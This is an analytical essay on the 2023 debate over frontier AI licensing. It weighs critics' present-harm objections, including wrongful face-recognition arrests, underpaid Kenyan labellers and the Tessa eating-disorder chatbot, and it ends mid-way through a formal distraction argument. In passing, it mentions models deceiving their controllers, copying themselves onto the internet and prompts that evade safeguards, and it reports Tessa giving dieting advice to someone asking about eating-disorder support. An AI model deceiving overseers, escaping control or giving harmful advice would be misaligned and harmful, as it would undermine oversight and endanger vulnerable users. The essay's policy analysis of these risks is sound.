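# Present-harm critiques of frontier AI licensing in 2023 and the alternatives civil society proposed

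## The 2023 licensing proposals and the groups that objected

Frontier AI licensing would require companies to get a government's permission to develop or release the most capable AI models. The proposal reached the United States Senate in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of its backers were AI companies and policy researchers who feared that later models might, for example, escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. AI ethics researchers, privacy and consumer organisations, civil-rights groups and unions objected. They argued that automated systems were already screening job applicants, spreading falsehoods and collecting personal data, and that licensing models that did not yet exist would not help the people those systems had hurt. In August 2023, three of the objecting organisations published Zero Trust AI Governance, one of the most detailed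 alternatives proposed by the critics.

Much of the vocabulary comes from a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023). It defines a frontier AI model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. A foundation model, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, learns from broad data, such as a very large body of text, and can be adapted to many different tasks. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because they want rules to apply before anybody has established what a new model can do. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include showing a non-expert how to make a new chemical or biological weapon, mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and deceiving the people meant to control the model. The definition excludes narrow systems, even deadly ones. When researchers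 set a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, it produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave a program like that to more targeted law.

Extreme risk means the chance of very large-scale harm, such as mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control over AI. Anderljung and colleagues write "severe" where others write "extreme", meaning significant physical harm or the disruption of key functions of society on a global scale. Present harm is harm that AI systems already in use do to identifiable people or groups, such as an applicant whom a screening tool rejects because of her race or a man whose voice a scammer clones.

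In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, traces licensing back to medieval land law and to a 1552 act of the English Parliament that required publicans to get a licence, in order to curb disorder in alehouses. On his account, a licence excludes everyone who lacks one and binds the holder to conditions. A regulator can refuse a licence before any damage occurs, whereas a fine comes afterwards, so licensing appeals to people who think the first accident might be the worst one.

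### From the pause letter to the extinction statement, March to May 2023

The year's first big intervention proposed a pause rather than licences. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose one if the laboratories would not agree to it quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

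In the longer term, the signatories wanted new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, ways to tell real media from synthetic, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions that could cope with the economic and political disruption. The zero-trust framework later included some of these demands, particularly liability and the labelling of synthetic media. The disagreement was over what the dangers were. The signatories put propaganda and lost jobs in the same paragraph as nonhuman minds that might one day replace humanity. The first research they cited as evidence of the risks was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who rejected the letter's use of it within days.

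Licensing entered the debate on 16 May, when a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard testimony from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Before anyone mentioned a licence, he listed harms that he said the country had already seen, including housing discrimination, the harassment of women and impersonation fraud.

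In *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman proposed to Senator John Kennedy a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and get out onto the internet. Auditors independent of both the company and the agency would check the results.

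Altman's answers to two other senators narrowed the plan. He agreed with Mazie Hirono that companies could be made to label generated images without a licensing scheme. He told her the scheme was meant for AI approaching artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work), and that the models of 2023 did not require a licensing agency. Jon Ossoff wanted a definition he could put in a law, and Altman told him that a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to write but one based on capabilities would be more accurate. When pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to change what a person believes or does and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He wanted smaller companies, individual researchers and open-source developers to be exempt from licensing.

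Altman was even less specific in writing. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities. These requirements differ greatly, because a company can register by telling the government what it is doing but needs the government's consent to get a licence.

Of the other two witnesses, Marcus leaned towards the model of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, with the developer making a safety case and outside scientists reviewing it. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the uses that put people at most risk, and companies would have to test the systems involved for bias. The industry therefore had no single position in May 2023, and IBM's view on this point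 was closer to that of licensing's later critics than to OpenAI's.

Microsoft endorsed licensing nine days later. In *Governing AI*, its president, Brad Smith (2023), divided the technology into three layers and proposed different law for each. A new agency would license highly capable foundation models, and the operators of the data centres that run them would also have legal duties. Smith thought existing law would often be enough for the applications people use, provided agencies and courts learned to enforce it. In August, the accountability groups (the research, privacy, consumer and civil-rights organisations that press companies to answer for present harms) put enforcement of existing law first on their own list of demands.

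On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement annoyed the objectors more than any other document that year. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement does not propose licensing or any other policy. The press release adds that it is crucial to address the harms people are already feeling, but that line is not part of the statement the signatories endorsed.

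### The July white paper

In July, Anderljung and colleagues published a much fuller case for the kind of regime that Altman and Smith had sketched. The AI industry had a large part in the paper but did not produce it alone. Eight of the 24 authors list an AI company or its research arm among their affiliations (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere For AI), and a ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The others come from think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for a New American Security, from universities including Toronto, Harvard and Cambridge, and from the law firm Akin Gump. No union, consumer organisation or privacy group appears among the affiliations. According to a note under the names, authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's employer.

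Its case for special rules rests on three problems. The first is that capabilities can appear without warning, during training or long after release. Users discovered, for example, that they could improve a language model's answers by telling it to reason step by step. The second is that people keep finding prompts that get around safeguards. The third is that models spread beyond the people given access to them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make the model work, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites.

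Anderljung and colleagues infer from these problems that rules for particular sectors, such as policing or the power grid, are not enough. Those rules target users whom a regulator can identify beforehand. If a dangerous capability can appear unexpectedly in a general-purpose model and then spread quickly to criminals or hostile governments, sector rules will miss part of the danger, and the state has to step in while the company is still building the model. Most of what is distinctive in the paper follows from this inference, which was necessarily a forecast in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues judged that no model then in use appeared to have such dangerous capabilities, and they listed how quickly these might arrive among their main uncertainties.

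They propose three building blocks of regulation:

1. Governments support a continuing process for writing safety standards, in which AI ethics and safety experts, academics and consumer representatives all take part.
2. Regulators gain sight of what developers are doing, through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.
3. Governments make developers comply with the standards.

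Anderljung and colleagues describe several ways to secure compliance, roughly in order of severity. The mildest is voluntary certification, which they expect to be insufficient. A supervisory authority could go further by publicly naming offenders, fining them and, in serious cases, keeping them out of the market. Requiring a licence would be stricter still.

Regulators could require a licence to deploy a model or a licence to develop one. Under a deployment licence, much as with drug approval, the developer would have to show that a finished model meets safety standards before releasing it widely. A company would need a development licence before training a model, and the licence might require it to guard against theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks of the training run. Anderljung and colleagues prefer to keep development licences available because a model can be stolen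 even if it is never released, and because companies test models on crowdworkers and use them internally well before launch. They concede that approval at the development stage is less common, but cite as precedents the special certificate that experimental aircraft need before testing and the American programme that requires laboratories to register if they hold certain dangerous pathogens.

They would reserve all this for the riskiest activities. They write that licensing is warranted only where evidence suggests a potential for large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate, and that applying it to the AI systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They do not settle how a regulator should identify the right models in advance. One option they discuss is to count the arithmetic operations used to train a model and exempt any model below a threshold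 such as 10^26, which they thought was perhaps more than any developer had yet used. The threshold would need to fall over time, since better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing. A threshold of 10^26 would probably have exempted every AI product on sale when the paper came out, including hiring software and chatbots.

The building blocks say little about what a developer would actually have to do. For that, Anderljung and colleagues suggest four initial safety standards:

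- The developer assesses the model's risks during and immediately after training. It looks for dangerous capabilities and checks how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. A capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without that access.
- Outside experts test the model as well, with enough access, money and time to do it properly, and their findings go to the public or to a regulator.
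- The assessed risk decides how the developer may release the model, on a scale of four tiers that runs from no extra restriction to no release.
- The developer keeps watching after release. It repeats a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months, and tightens the safeguards if the model proves riskier than expected.

They thought all four would probably suit ordinary foundation models too, and they acknowledged that the tests the standards depend on were at an early stage.

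Anderljung and colleagues describe frontier rules as "one part of a broader policy portfolio" and say governments should deal urgently with the risks of current systems. They acknowledge that their proposal leaves many harms untouched, and they list the concentration of power and regulatory capture among its possible side effects. It is therefore wrong to accuse them of denying present harm. A fairer complaint is that they spend some thirty pages designing frontier rules and only a few sentences on the rest of the portfolio, though this is normal for a paper on a narrow subject. The objectors doubted that legislators would go on to the rest of the portfolio.

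### The objectors

The critics included researchers, unions and consumer organisations. The best known of the researchers was Gebru, who had left Google in a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper and founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021. DAIR studies how AI affects people who have little say in its design, including the low-paid workers who label the data used to train models. Unions took up the subject because of AI's use in hiring, dismissal and workplace surveillance, and because they feared employers would use it to replace their members. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, had gone on strike two weeks before Altman testified, with limits on AI among its demands. Consumer organisations, such as Public Citizen in the United States and the European federation BEUC, worked on fraud, manipulation and unsafe products.

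Civil-rights groups mostly wanted the White House to act on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of protections that the administration had published without making them binding. In early August, according to CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public*, a coalition led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Center for American Progress wrote to the president, urging him to include the Blueprint in the executive order on AI that his staff were drafting.

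Three organisations wrote the zero-trust framework. The AI Now Institute studies the social consequences of AI and the industry behind it, focusing on commercial surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection and competition law, invited the institute's leaders to advise it on AI. The institute has operated independently since mid-2022 and takes no money from corporate donors. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), founded in 1994, works through advocacy, research and litigation. It has helped develop the FTC's authority over privacy and has pressed Congress for a comprehensive privacy law, which the United States still lacked in 2023. Accountable Tech campaigns against the power of large technology companies through legislation, regulation and direct advocacy.

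### August to November 2023

Accountable Tech (2023) announced the framework on 10 August, the day before DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas where AI companies had agreed to let the public attack their models. The White House had encouraged that exercise, and several of the same companies had signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House in July. The framework's first target was therefore self-regulation. "The harms from recklessly implemented AI are happening right now," said Ben Winters, senior counsel at EPIC, in the announcement.

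Accountable Tech's *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023) has three principles:

1. The government should act at once, by vigorously enforcing the laws that already exist.
2. New rules should be bright-line rules, which forbid a defined act outright and which officials can easily administer.
3. At each phase of an AI system's life, the company should carry the burden of proving that the system is not harmful.

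The three organisations do not mention Anderljung and colleagues or discuss licences for AI models, but their complaint about the industry fits the events of May. They write that industry leaders had played up the long-term threat of extinction, asked Congress for a new agency and praised proposals that would slow everything down, while racing one another to release more powerful products. The groups distrusted any regime that takes years to set up, is too complicated to enforce, or leaves injured people to prove their own case. Winters told CyberScoop that they were not endorsing a new regulator for AI. They were not against approval before release, since their third principle leads to something very like it. They wanted it to cover hiring and medical tools as well as large language models, and they wanted agencies to enforce existing law in the meantime.

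Governments took up the frontier agenda on 1 and 2 November, when the United Kingdom held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a joint declaration on the first day (UK government, 2023). Days before the summit, more than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the British Trades Union Congress, had protested that it shut out the people AI was already affecting.

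*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) briefly addresses the objecting groups' concerns, noting that AI is already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and calling fairness, bias, privacy and data protection critically important. Its concrete agenda, however, focuses on frontier AI. The governments undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in proportion to them, with safety testing and more openness from developers, but none promised to require a licence. Their definition of frontier AI was slightly broader than that of Anderljung and colleagues, since it included some narrow systems with harmful capabilities.

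## Discrimination, labour and consumer harms outside a frontier threshold

The accountability groups' plainest objection to the frontier proposals concerned scope, and it runs as follows:

1. Most of the harm that anyone has documented comes from AI systems that are not frontier models.
2. Rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power, or only to models with dangerous capabilities, do not reach those systems.
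3. Frontier rules therefore leave most documented harm alone.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and Anderljung and colleagues had already conceded it. The first premise was also true almost by definition in 2023, because they judged that no model then in use was dangerous enough to need a licence. The recorded harms therefore had not come from the capabilities they wanted to license.

A bolder version of the premise, that harm comes mostly from narrow systems such as software that screens job applicants and not from large general-purpose models such as GPT-4, is much harder to defend. The critics themselves supplied counterexamples. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Emily Bender, the linguist who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, list wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing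 and health care, and wage theft, none of which requires a language model. Yet they spend much of the article on ChatGPT and its rivals, which they accuse of filling the internet with plausible falsehoods and repeating the bigotry in their training data. The zero-trust framework from Accountable Tech and its partners has a similar mixture, and its first example of unsafe products is chatbots that "confidently spew falsehoods."

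Claims about "most" harms are hard to check. A wrongful arrest leaves court papers, but a chatbot's false answer usually leaves no trace outside one person's browser, and there is no obvious way to decide how many false answers equal one wrongful arrest.

### Time, evidence and victims

In 2023, people on both sides switched between three different contrasts when they used the phrase "present harm". The first is between harm happening now and harm happening later. The second is between documented and hypothetical harm. The third is between harms that fall on some people and extinction, which would fall on everyone.

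Hanna and Bender combine the first two when they contrast "existing dangers" with the "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". Jenna Burrell, director of research at the institute Data & Society, treats them more separately in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (2023). She takes her point about time from a 2010 book by Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell, who observed that technologists like to talk about a future just around the corner, which relieves them of responsibility for what their products do today. On evidence, she argues that a warning of extinction creates urgency but is "ultimately unfalsifiable", since nobody can disprove an event that has not happened yet.

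That criticism is fair to the one-sentence extinction statement, which gives no date, mechanism or probability, but less fair to the wider case for frontier rules, because researchers can test parts of it. For example, they can measure whether a model helps a novice plan how to make a pathogen without waiting for a novice to make one. The drug-discovery program's list of poisons was also a documented result, although nobody had been harmed.

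Present harms can go undocumented when the people affected do not know about them and so cannot complain. The AI Incident Database's *Police Use of Facial Recognition Software Causes Wrongful Arrests Without Defendant Knowledge* summarises a Washington Post investigation which found that American police had often not told defendants that face recognition played a part in their arrest.

The contrast between harms to some people and harms to everyone is about fairness. People who never expect to face a police line-up lose little by waiting for better rules on face recognition. But present harms do not always affect fewer people than future ones. If synthetic text is making reliable information harder to find, as Hanna and Bender argue, it already affects nearly everyone who reads, while a future attack with an AI-designed weapon might kill only the people of a single city.

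Critics contrast present and future harms by evidence, victims and time, and each contrast supports a different conclusion. Better evidence about future dangers would address a complaint about evidence, but not the complaint that Black defendants bear the harm from a police department's software. The point about time is the weakest of the three on its own, because a harm that is some years off can still need early action. Anderljung and colleagues argued for starting in 2023 because regulatory regimes take a long time to build and AI moves quickly. Present harm is defined by time and victims. The quality of the evidence is a separate question, and the answer differs a good deal between policing, work and consumer products.

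### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, but the suspect in the surveillance footage was not. According to Michigan Public (2023), software had flagged her as a possible match for someone in a petrol station's video, police had put her picture in a photo line-up, and the victim had chosen it. The police chief, James White, blamed his department's investigation, not the software. Michigan Public reported his remarks on 10 August, the day the zero-trust framework came out.

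The way the technology works shows that both explanations are partly right. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes how a neural network turns a suspect's picture into a numerical representation and compares it with those of other faces in a gallery, such as mug shots or driving-licence photographs. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system reports a match when the score passes a chosen cutoff. Often it returns a list of candidates for an officer to judge.

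Lauren Yu and Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) point out in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* that facial recognition software looks for similar faces, so an innocent person it returns will tend to look like the suspect. If police put that person's photograph in a line-up beside strangers who look less like the suspect, the witness will naturally pick the lookalike. The witness then seems to confirm the match independently, although the lookalike was in the line-up only because the software returned the photograph. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

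When the ACLU publicised Woodruff's case in August 2023, she was the sixth person to report a false accusation after a police face-recognition search. All six were Black. Yu and Wessler's list had grown to 14 by April 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the total at 15 in June. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) adds Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in Kentucky in 2024 for suspected cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Kentucky is not among the states on the ACLU's June list, so the known total is at least 16. These counts are imprecise, and the Federation of American Scientists reported only "at least nine" in March 2026.

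Only sixteen wrongful arrests involving face recognition are known from a period of about seven years, but some of those arrested spent months in jail. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, was jailed for six months over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. No witness identified her. Detectives compared two photographs and thought the women looked alike, but none of them checked whether she could have been in Maryland at the time. Christopher Gatlin was jailed for 17 months in Missouri. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because defendants seldom learn about the search. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, though this figure does not show how many of the matches were wrong.

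These arrests are less clear evidence of discrimination by the software than the critics suggested. A 2019 study by NIST, the US government's standards institute, found that most of the algorithms it tested were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences, and recent victims, including the Florida man of the title, have been white. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that bias may be greater in grainy surveillance pictures than in benchmark tests, and most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black.

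The people using the software can also discriminate through their choices, such as where to install it, and a less biased algorithm would not change that. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid installed face recognition mainly in stores in non-white neighbourhoods, and one false match led to the search of an 11-year-old girl. The company later received a five-year federal ban on using the technology in its stores.

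The frontier proposals would not have covered any of this. Face recognition is a narrow system, and the definition of Anderljung and colleagues excludes narrow systems. Face recognition would also fall far below a computing threshold. Most publicly available systems have only tens of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even on generous assumptions (50 million parameters, 1,000 operations per parameter for each image, 100 million images and 20 passes through the whole set), training would take about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the 10^26 that Anderljung and colleagues offered as an example. Lowering the threshold is not a plausible fix, because one low enough to cover police face recognition would also cover vast numbers of harmless programs.

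### Data labelling, automated management and young workers' jobs

A company that wants its chatbot to avoid describing child abuse needs people to read and label descriptions of it. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) traced some of that work to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India. Sama marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company and claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text snippets, some describing murder, torture and sexual abuse in graphic detail. The labels helped OpenAI build a tool that tags such material, and OpenAI confirmed that Kenyan workers had contributed to it. TIME, which published the investigation, put the workers' take-home pay at between about $1.32 and $2 an hour.

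An investigation of a single supplier cannot show how common such pay is. Hanna and Bender treat low pay as normal in the industry. They describe contractors doing repetitive and often traumatic work in a worldwide race to the bottom on pay. DAIR lists "exploited workers filtering hateful content" among the harms that have occurred since *Stochastic Parrots* was published.

The scope objection fits this case less neatly than it fits the arrests. The Kenyan workers were helping to build ChatGPT, the best-known general-purpose AI product in the world and the direct forerunner of the models that Altman wanted to license. The GPT models of 2023 fell below his proposed threshold, but lowering it would not have helped the workers. None of the four safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues suggested concerns the pay or health of the people who make a model, so an inspector could have tested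 ChatGPT for every dangerous capability on their list without checking what Sama paid.

The frontier proposals do not cover labour conditions as a subject, whatever the size of the model. Stricter safety rules might even have created more work for human labellers. Anderljung and colleagues recommend several safeguards for risky models, including further training to make them avoid dangerous instructions, and in 2023 companies relied on human labellers for much of that training.

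Automated management is the use of software to assign shifts, monitor people at work or calculate their pay. Hanna and Bender say that it subjects workers to "run-of-the-mill wage theft" and that it is spreading, but they give no figures, so this is the least well documented of the labour harms they list. These programs are usually narrow, and a frontier threshold would not cover them, just as it would not cover face recognition.

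Job losses belong on the list as well, and the evidence about them has improved since 2023. Hanna and Bender's complaint was that employers dismissed people from stable jobs and hired them back at lower pay to correct a machine's output, a fear that helped set off that year's strikes in Hollywood. Three studies from 2026 looked for wider effects on young workers:

- Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
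- The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. It found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.
- Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

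The Canadian result is a reason not to blame AI for every bad year in the youth labour market. Together, the studies suggest that some employers are hiring fewer beginners in exposed occupations, but they do not support claims of mass unemployment. A statistician may be able to identify the group harmed, but an applicant who never hears back cannot tell whether a language model, a weak economy or a better candidate was the reason. Frontier licensing would not help that applicant. The model involved might be well above the computing threshold, but companies build models to do work such as a junior analyst's, and the ability to do it is not a dangerous capability as Anderljung and colleagues defined the term.

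### The eating-disorder chatbot

The consumer case came to light between Altman's testimony and the July white paper. In May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing a helpline that had run for more than 20 years and promoting a chatbot named Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa replied that she could lose one to two pounds a week, should eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and should run a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. For someone with an eating disorder, a focus on losing weight can make the illness worse, though such advice might seem harmless to most people. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it her screenshots.

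Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead the team that built Tessa, said it could originally choose only among prewritten responses because the team did not think AI was ready for these patients. In 2022 Cass, the company that ran Tessa for NEDA, added a question-and-answer feature with generative AI that could compose new replies. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about the change and that the charity would never have approved it.

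Not every complaint concerned the generative feature. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. Rauws said this text came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

It is unclear how many people Tessa harmed. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot had 2,500 users, and outsiders cannot tell how many of them received diet advice. The published screenshots come from professionals who were testing the chatbot, and they do not show that any patient relapsed.

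The loss of the helpline probably affected more people. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, nearly 70,000 people had used it in the previous year. NEDA withdrew Tessa two days before it was due to replace the human staff, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Thompson later said the charity had never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

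The 2023 definition probably would not have covered Tessa. The scripted version was not a foundation model and had not learned from data. The later version may have run on a general-purpose language model, but it dates from 2022, so it was probably below the 10^26 threshold. Tessa would also have needed no extra restriction under the white paper's four-tier scale, because it was no more of a threat to global security than the scale's example of such a model, a chatbot that can answer elementary-school questions about biology.

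Tessa is an awkward case for both sides because it fell outside the scope of the frontier proposals but failed in just the way the white paper describes. A company altered the system after release, it began to give answers its designers had not foreseen, and the organisation offering it to the public found out from a user. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that developers repeat a light risk assessment before any large update and keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly. These practices were well suited to Tessa, and Cass would have benefited from following the first.

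### Frontier rules as a supplement

Defenders of the frontier proposals could accept all three cases and keep their position, since Anderljung and colleagues had offered frontier rules only as a supplement to work on current systems. They wanted these rules to cover only models that could do harm so serious that remedies after the event would be insufficient. A court can award Woodruff damages but could not put right a pandemic. This principle is reasonable, and the law follows it elsewhere. Nuclear power stations, for example, are licensed because of the harm they could do, and the licences are not expected to address unrelated harms.

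Limiting licensing to frontier models rests on the assumption that remedies for ordinary harm work. Williams spent six months in jail even though the prosecution eventually collapsed, which shows how poor those remedies can be. The United States in 2023 also lacked some of the rules that frontier licensing was meant to supplement. It had no comprehensive privacy law, and its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was not binding. Even so, the scope objection by itself shows only that frontier rules are not enough, which their proponents had already said. It counts against adopting them only if governments would pass frontier rules in place of protections against present harm.

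Some defenders would add that general-purpose models also cause present harm, and that rules for developers could reduce it at the source. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that tests of a model's controllability might cover invented facts and unintentional toxic content, two faults that Hanna and Bender criticize. They also want governments to pioneer methods for testing AI in health care, finance and hiring. A developer that followed this advice would probably release a chatbot with fewer such faults.

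But these passages are recommendations about AI in general, while the licence would depend only on severe risk. If a company's model passed every test for biological weapons and cyberattacks, the company could sell it to a landlord for screening tenants, and the regulator would have no reason under the frontier licence to ask which tenants the model rejected.

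## Does attention to extreme risk distract from present harm?

The critics expected a government that worked on frontier rules to do less about present harms than it otherwise would have. Those harms included face recognition and the underpayment of data labellers. Their reason, the distraction argument, was that attention to extreme risk takes attention, money or political effort away from present harm.

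The claim that attention to extreme risk distracts from present harm is causal, and it could be false even if every wrongful arrest on the ACLU's list happened as described. In 2023 most people asserted or denied it without testing it. Researchers have since tested parts of it, and the evidence is much better on what the public worries about than on how legislators spend their time.

### The critics' case in 2023

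The pause letter provoked the first full statement of the argument. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, in support of its opening line, which warned of AI with "human-competitive intelligence". The four replied on 31 March 2023 in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They attributed the harms of AI to the people and companies that deploy it, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

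They did not reject the whole letter. As Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported, they agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks and records of origin that help people tell real media from synthetic, and pointed out that they had proposed these themselves in 2021. Their complaint was that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed such measures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the dangers they would have put first:

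- companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to make products that enrich a few firms;
- synthetic media spread, reproducing oppression and making information less reliable;
- power collects in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

The four also objected to the letter's description of AI. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text and to hold the machine responsible instead of its builders. On this view, apocalyptic language misdirects blame as well as taking up attention.

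Mitchell, by then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, answered that citing people meant only claiming their support for the sentence in question. This was a poor defence, since the people cited objected to a phrase in that sentence. The institute had a better one on its website, where it said it was concerned about present harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers.

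Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, made the political version of the charge. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, she says that the letter's focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need". Hanna and Bender later suggested how this happens. In their Scientific American article they argue that corporate laboratories publish unscientific reports about what their models can do, that people worried about extinction cite those reports, and that regulators end up studying imaginary scenarios. (Whether the companies profit from this is a separate matter.)

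The largest group to make the argument wrote to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The TUC, the British federation of trade unions, organised the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The more than 100 signatories included the American union federation AFL-CIO, Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They called the summit a closed-door event that focused too much on speculation about remote risks from systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. They pointed instead to workers fired by an algorithm, borrowers profiled by postcode, predictive policing, and small businesses and artists being squeezed out.

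The signatories wrote to Sunak that solving present problems would lay the foundations for managing future risks, so they did not present the two as competing. On the day the extinction statement came out, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) had taken a similar position in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They thought that extreme risks belonged in the conversation but should not dominate it, because other risks were as important and much more urgent. They also doubted that a society unwilling to deal with the AI it already had would cope with anything worse.

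### A formal version

Two years later seven researchers, most of them philosophers, set the argument out as numbered premises. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the reconstruction comes partly from the side that the argument attacks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, do not attribute it to any particular critic. It runs as follows:

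1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - hype and investment increase;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders aim their legislation at possible future AI.
2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
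3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

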